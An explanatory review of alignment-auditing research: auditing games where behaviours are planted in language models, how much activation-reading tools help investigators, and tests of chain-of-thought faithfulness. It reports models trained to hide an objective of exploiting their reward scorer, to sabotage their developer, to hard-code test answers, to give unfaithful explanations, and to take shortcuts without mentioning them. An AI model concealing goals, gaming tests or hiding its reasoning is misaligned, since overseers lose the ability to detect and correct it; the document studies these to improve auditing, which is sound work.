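Networks built to run a known program are tiny compared with the language models that people use. In an auditing game, researchers get a known answer in a full language model by training a behaviour into it, then ask investigators who do not know the behaviour to find it. A tool's uplift is how much more often investigators succeed with it than without it. Tools that read a model's activations have given uplift in some of these games, but the amount depends heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Three such tools gave no uplift on behaviours that models had picked up in ordinary training.

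### From human teams to automated investigators

In the best-known game, from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to pursue the objective of exploiting flaws in the software that scored its answers, and not to reveal that objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four human teams found it. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques the teams used. The game showed that investigators could find such an objective, but four teams using several techniques are too few to measure how much any one technique helped.

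People also can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes automated investigators that can start afresh each time. One of them solved Marks's game in 13% of its attempts, and pooling the findings of many attempts raised this to 42%.

Sheshadri and colleagues then built a much larger game by training 14 behaviours into Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta. One version always flatters the user. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic.

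The team planted the behaviour in half of the models by training them on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which the model had behaved this way. Many models then admitted to the behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the models trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, compared with 9% for those trained on conversations.

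The team therefore trained the models again on conversations with the admissions removed. A stricter method also penalised the original admissions and cut the two rates to about 2% and 1%. The team planted each behaviour in two ways and hid it in two ways, which produced 56 models in all.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model from Anthropic. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. At the end of each investigation, it made ten guesses at the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if another language model judged that any of them matched. It investigated each model 16 times with each set-up.

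| Extra tool | Behaviour found |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with contexts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| Continuing replies whose first words a helper model chose | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
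| Pushing the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools do not use the model's internals. The five tools that read or change activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% in one group, the models trained on documents and then given the milder training against admissions. They lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stricter training. In the hardest group, which combined the stricter training with planted conversations, none of the 12 tools improved on plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

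Some of the successes relied on traces left by the planting. When the investigator had the model write the user's side of a conversation, the version that favours Anthropic's researchers produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers, because its training conversations were full of them. With this method, the investigator found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs on the models with milder training, although it rarely found it by chatting. Having the model continue raw text likewise worked best on models whose planted behaviour came from raw text. A behaviour that arose some other way might not leave such traces.

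The success rates also do not account for false reports. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and nine wrong guesses do not lower the investigator's score. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) did include null systems. A person working with an automated investigator identified three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of two benign ones. Two benign models are weak evidence about false reports, because an audit that wrongly flagged three-quarters of such models would still clear both about one time in 16. The saboteurs had also not been trained to hide what they did.

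### Evidence that the investigator did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the investigator, by checking whether its output contained strong evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to raise the investigator's success rate. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and traced it to several causes.

Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. In two-thirds of the runs where it could continue raw text on its own, it never did. The helper model made a difference by supplying many varied prompts at once. In other runs the tool distracted the investigator from better approaches. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as a wish for self-preservation. Pushing the activations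 towards honesty made models admit to faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads.

The investigator could also miss the right hypothesis despite good evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. Sparse autoencoders found features about the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code. Another model grows more cheerful as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the investigator mistook it for sycophancy.

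One model is sceptical of AI regulation when it discusses specific laws. On one version of this model, the investigator found the behaviour in one of 16 runs by chatting alone, and in eight of 16 with sparse autoencoders, which turned up features about regulation and criticism of government. Reading the model's activations helped here, but less than two of the helper-assisted techniques, which use only the model's text and each succeeded in 15 of 16 runs.

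### Models that follow a known decision tree

If a model explains itself truthfully, there may be no need to look inside it. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this by controlling what the model says about itself. They trained 720 copies of the small language model Gemma 2 2B to answer yes or no according to a decision tree. In one scenario, the model receives ten facts about a car and decides whether to buy it. The tree uses one to four of these facts.

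The team trained a third of the models to give the true reason after each answer, a third to give a false reason that named only facts the tree ignores, and a third to give no reason. For each model, an automated predictor then received ten cases with the model's answers, sometimes with the output of one tool, and predicted the model's answers to 90 more. The table gives the predictor's accuracy.

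| Added to the ten cases | Models trained to give no reason | True reason | False reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| A search for decision trees that fit the ten cases | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

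Asking the model for its reasons worked best when they were true, but false reasons were worse than none. Only the two gradient-based methods reliably did better than showing the predictor the cases alone. Relevance patching, a refinement of the plain gradient method, improved on the cases alone by about four to six points. Its lead grew to about ten points when the predictor saw only three cases from models that gave no reasons or false ones.

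The last row makes this advantage look smaller. The search did not use the models' internals, but it did use the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which the predictor lacked. It came within 0.2 points of relevance patching on the models that gave false reasons. Reading the internals still helped to identify which facts mattered. For models that gave no reasons, Zhong and colleagues scored how well the facts named in each predicted rule matched those in the tree, counting both omissions and wrong additions. Relevance patching scored 78.4%, the search 68.0% and the bare cases 61.6%. Part of this gain did not show up in the accuracy figures because the predictor also had to find the right cut-offs, such as the price above which the model refuses a car.

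Gradients probably did better because they estimate how much the output would change if an input changed, which is close to what the predictor needs. Other tools mostly describe what the input contains. Zhong and colleagues checked this by measuring what made a tool's scores vary from one fact to another. Whether the tree used the fact accounted for about 56% of the variation with relevance patching, but only 2% with the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words they make most likely. Which fact it was accounted for 47% of the logit lens's variation, so a tool of that kind will report "colour" for a car whether or not the model uses colour.

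These are small models doing an artificial task, so the exact gains may not carry over to other settings. Zhong and colleagues argue that failures in such a favourable setting are a bad sign for harder ones. Their argument is reasonable only if the models are otherwise normal, but later work found that many of them were abnormal.

### The same behaviour, planted in different ways

In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues published a direct test of whether the planting method matters. They planted three harmless behaviours in two language models of about a billion weights each, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the topic is military. They used seven training methods for each behaviour and adjusted the training until nearly all versions showed it about equally often. AuditBench had not matched its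 models this way, so some of the differences between its groups may come from how strong the behaviours were.

Even with this control, the tools' success varied greatly between versions of the same behaviour. Activation oracles, language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, recovered the behaviour in 41.1% of trials on average. The team also trained new models to imitate the original models' replies. These imitators showed the behaviour about as often, but the oracles' success rate on them fell to 16.3%.

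One of the seven methods tried to copy how a behaviour might arise naturally. OLMo's developers had published the data from its final stages of training, so the team could alter some of that data and repeat the stage instead of adding a narrow course of training at the end. The oracles nearly always did worst or second worst on models trained this way. The order of the other methods varied between behaviours and between the two language models, so no simple correction would make results on one kind of planted behaviour apply to another. Shuffling the order of the training data made little difference, so chance is unlikely to explain these results, though the team tried this only with the cake facts.

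The tools in these trials also compared each model with the original from before the planting, and they generally did worse without it. This comparison is often impossible in practice, because developers have no such original for a behaviour that emerged along with everything else the model learned.

In *How to Train Your Model Organism* (October 2026), Wang, Bau and Wallace suggest that part of the variation comes from damage. Training aimed only at planting a behaviour can harm a model in other ways. Two of Szablewski's models each gave the false cake facts about 71% of the time, but one of them got stuck repeating itself on ordinary questions. Wang and colleagues also tested 80 Pando models that had learned to give no reasons, and these kept about 86% of the original model's score on a test of general conversation. Some could no longer give any reason when asked, because they had learned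 to produce a single word. Retraining them on pairs of better and worse answers, instead of on single correct answers, undid much of the damage.

Wang and colleagues saw similar trends in Pando's other conditions. The comparison between questioning a model and looking inside it therefore used models that were worse at conversation than the original, and some of the models trained to give no reasons could hardly be questioned at all.

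Less damaged models were sometimes easier to read. Among 19 of Szablewski's models, the logit lens did better on those that kept more general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Wang and colleagues found mixed results when they planted three kinds of medical bias in another language model. They used the Jacobian lens, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for differences between layers. It revealed more about a racial bias in models with better medical accuracy, but less about a gender bias in models that conversed better. These are correlations, and Wang and colleagues do not claim that damage causes the difference.

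They also propose a cheap repair, which is to average the trained weights with the original ones:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × trained weights

The value of q sets how much of the new training the model keeps, from none at 0 to all at 1. In one model biased by patients' age, the bias stayed at full strength down to q = 0.8, but at 0.6 it was too weak to count as planted. Lowering q also brought the model's medical accuracy closer to that of the original model.

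### An error caused by two names

A planted behaviour always has something artificial about it, so Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for behaviours that nobody had planted. In one of their examples, from August 2026, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing a function called randomNum. It takes two numbers, named max and min, and returns

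(a random whole number from 0 to max − 1) + min

When max is 10 and min is 2, the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misdescribed the range in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the two parameters a and b without changing the arithmetic, the error appeared in one of 30 replies.

The names had caused the error. Other pairs that suggest a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also produced it, while "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed it. This explains the error in terms of the prompt, but not what happens inside the network when it processes "max".

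Karvonen and colleagues found thousands of such cases automatically. They gave models prompts taken mostly from real conversations, collected 30 replies to each, and had Claude Opus 4.6 pick out behaviour that seemed unexpected. Claude then proposed causes and tested them by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times per behaviour, with 30 new replies after each edit. A second model counted how often the behaviour appeared, using a yes-or-no question fixed in advance.

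The researchers used only the measured results of the edits as correct answers, because many of Claude's written explanations were probably incomplete. Each test item was a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour's frequency by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped claims in between. For example, renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 83 points, so the claim about that edit is true.

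The gap between 15 and 50 points keeps random variation from determining the labels. If a behaviour appears in half of all replies and there are 30 replies on each side, an edit with no effect would produce an apparent change of 15 points or more about a quarter of the time, but a change of 50 points or more only about once in 10,000 tries. The false claims were not easy to dismiss, because each came from an edit that Claude had thought promising enough to try.

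### Three tools and no uplift

The next step resembled an auditing game. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a claim, and gave the probability that the claim was true. It then did the same with one of three tools, which it could use up to five times:

- Sparse autoencoders listed the features that were active at chosen words.
- Activation oracles answered its questions about a chosen part of the conversation.
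- Natural-language autoencoders described the activations at chosen words in ordinary prose.

The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B, with two other language models also used as predictors. Each score is the chance that the predictor rated a randomly chosen true claim more probable than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Available to the predictor | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
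|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracles | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoders | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoders | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second, smaller model under study, and it did not change with the number of tool calls or words. The researchers also had another AI model spend a night trying to improve the instructions for each tool, without success.

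The tools did affect the predictions. Natural-language autoencoders changed Claude's verdict on 10% to 16% of the claims, usually towards predicting that the edit would have no effect. Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the new errors and corrections roughly cancelled out.

One case from an earlier run shows how a tool could mislead. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as a default setting for an unrelated function, and changing that setting removed the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers. The predictor concluded that the setting didn't matter, although it had leaned towards the right answer without the tool.

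The descriptions usually covered both the part of the prompt that the edit changed and the behaviour itself, but an explicit statement that one caused the other appeared for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could work out from the conversation.

Karvonen and colleagues think this is why such tools do better on planted behaviours. A model trained to keep a secret word may have that word active even when the conversation has nothing to do with it, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. In the randomNum case, "max" and "min" are in the prompt, so nothing seems out of place. This explanation fits the evidence, but it overstates the contrast with planted behaviours, since the same kinds of tools also failed on AuditBench's harder models.

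### What the null result leaves open

Karvonen and colleagues allowed the tools only to read activations, not to change them. Someone who could edit the prompt could run the experiment whose result they had to predict, and changing the activations would come close to that. The rule is fair, but it excludes activation patching and other interventions on a network's internal parts. Gradients were also not among the three tools tested, though they had done best in Pando and need no intervention. The study is therefore evidence against three ways of describing activations, but it did not test other uses of a model's internals.

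Every correct answer also came from editing a prompt. Developers most want to look inside a model when no edit can settle the question, for example when they suspect that it recognised a test without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues regard their result as a bad sign for these cases, but it may be a weaker sign than they suggest. Detecting a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested only requires showing that the suspicion is present. The descriptions in this study were fairly accurate about what was present, although they failed to identify what it caused.

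For Gemma, the researchers filtered 4,433 claims down to 1,294 by balancing true and false claims and removing any with a vague mechanism, an edit that changed several things at once, or a result that did not repeat. The tools gave no uplift on the unfiltered claims either, so the filtering matters less than one might expect. But even the unfiltered set contains only behaviours that appear in at least 30% of replies and causes that Claude proposed testing, so it lacks rare behaviours with obscure causes, where a tool might help most. Some effects may also be impossible to predict without running the edit, so nobody knows how far above 0.81 a perfect tool could score.

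Another defence of these tools is that they suggest explanations nobody would otherwise consider. The researchers examined four published cases in which natural-language autoencoders had suggested a cause. They described each behaviour, without its cause, to two language models whose training data predated the publication. In every case, the cause was among the model's first three guesses at least 60% of the time. The tool was therefore not needed to come up with the idea in these cases, though four is a small sample.

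### Removing a planted hint

Language models can also explain their own answers, and researchers usually test these explanations with an intervention. A researcher adds a hint to a question, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", and the model answers B. The researcher then removes the hint and asks again. If the answer changes, the hint influenced it, and a faithful explanation of the first answer should have mentioned the hint. Miles Turpin and colleagues drew wide attention to this test in 2023 by showing that models often followed a hint and then gave other reasons for the answer.

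The test is now much less useful for the strongest models, because they seldom follow such hints. A model that ignores every hint can't fail the test, even if its explanations are unfaithful in other ways. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), and report that Anthropic dropped the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025).

They propose a measure that needs no hints. One model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model then predicts how the first will answer a related question, with and without seeing the explanation. The gain is

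(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or a third of the errors removed. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on about 7,000 pairs of questions about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations raised accuracy, and the best removed about a third of the errors.

Any sensible explanation might help a predictor, even if it is unfaithful. To check, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. These substitutes helped less than the model's own explanations, even when they came from a stronger model. Some explanations were still badly misleading. GPT-5.2 justified one moral decision by the principle that it would not actively cause harm. It abandoned this principle when the researchers swapped the genders in the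 story, though its explanations never mentioned gender.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) tried to train models to be open about following hints, not to stop following them. They rewarded written reasoning that let a second model predict what the answer would have been without the hint. When a hint had changed the answer but the reasoning didn't mention it, the model rewrote the reasoning to admit this and was then trained on the new version. In one example, a trained model argued that eating a spouse's last doughnut was wrong, then added that it would change its answer to agree with the user.

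Training raised the score on the hint test by about 35 points, but the gain on more general questions was only about 2 points. Those questions changed the original in other ways, for example by asking for the least of something instead of the most. The two figures are on different scales. The second is ordinary accuracy, while the first combines two rates:

score = √(share of influential hints detected × share of harmless hints correctly cleared)

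If the second model detects 20% of influential hints and clears 95% of harmless ones, the score is about 44%. Detecting 80% would raise it to 87%. The score started low and had much more room to rise, so the ratio of 35 to 2 exaggerates the difference. But other results also suggest that the models had learned something narrow. Training on hints did not carry over to the general questions. On two of the four sets of general questions, prediction improved because the model's answers had become more predictable, not because its reasoning was more informative. And when a hint was against an answer instead of for it, the score rose only from 53% to 57%.

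Training can also make a model less open. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts then fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts taken without a mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Karvonen and colleagues had more success with varied training data. They trained two models on the results of their own prompt edits, then asked each model whether removing a hint would change its answer, which the training had not covered. When the hint was a user's opinion about a personal dispute, the smaller model, Qwen3-8B, always answered yes before training. After training, it answered yes for 82% of the hints that had mattered and 9% of those that had not. The larger model, with 397 billion weights, never answered yes before training. Afterwards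 it answered yes for only 11% of the hints that had mattered and none of those that had not.

This improvement does not show that the models had learned to observe their own workings. Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size to predict each other, using the same records. Each model predicted the other as accurately as the other predicted itself. In Mayne's study, a model's own explanations had an advantage over other models' explanations, but the other models had no such records to learn from.
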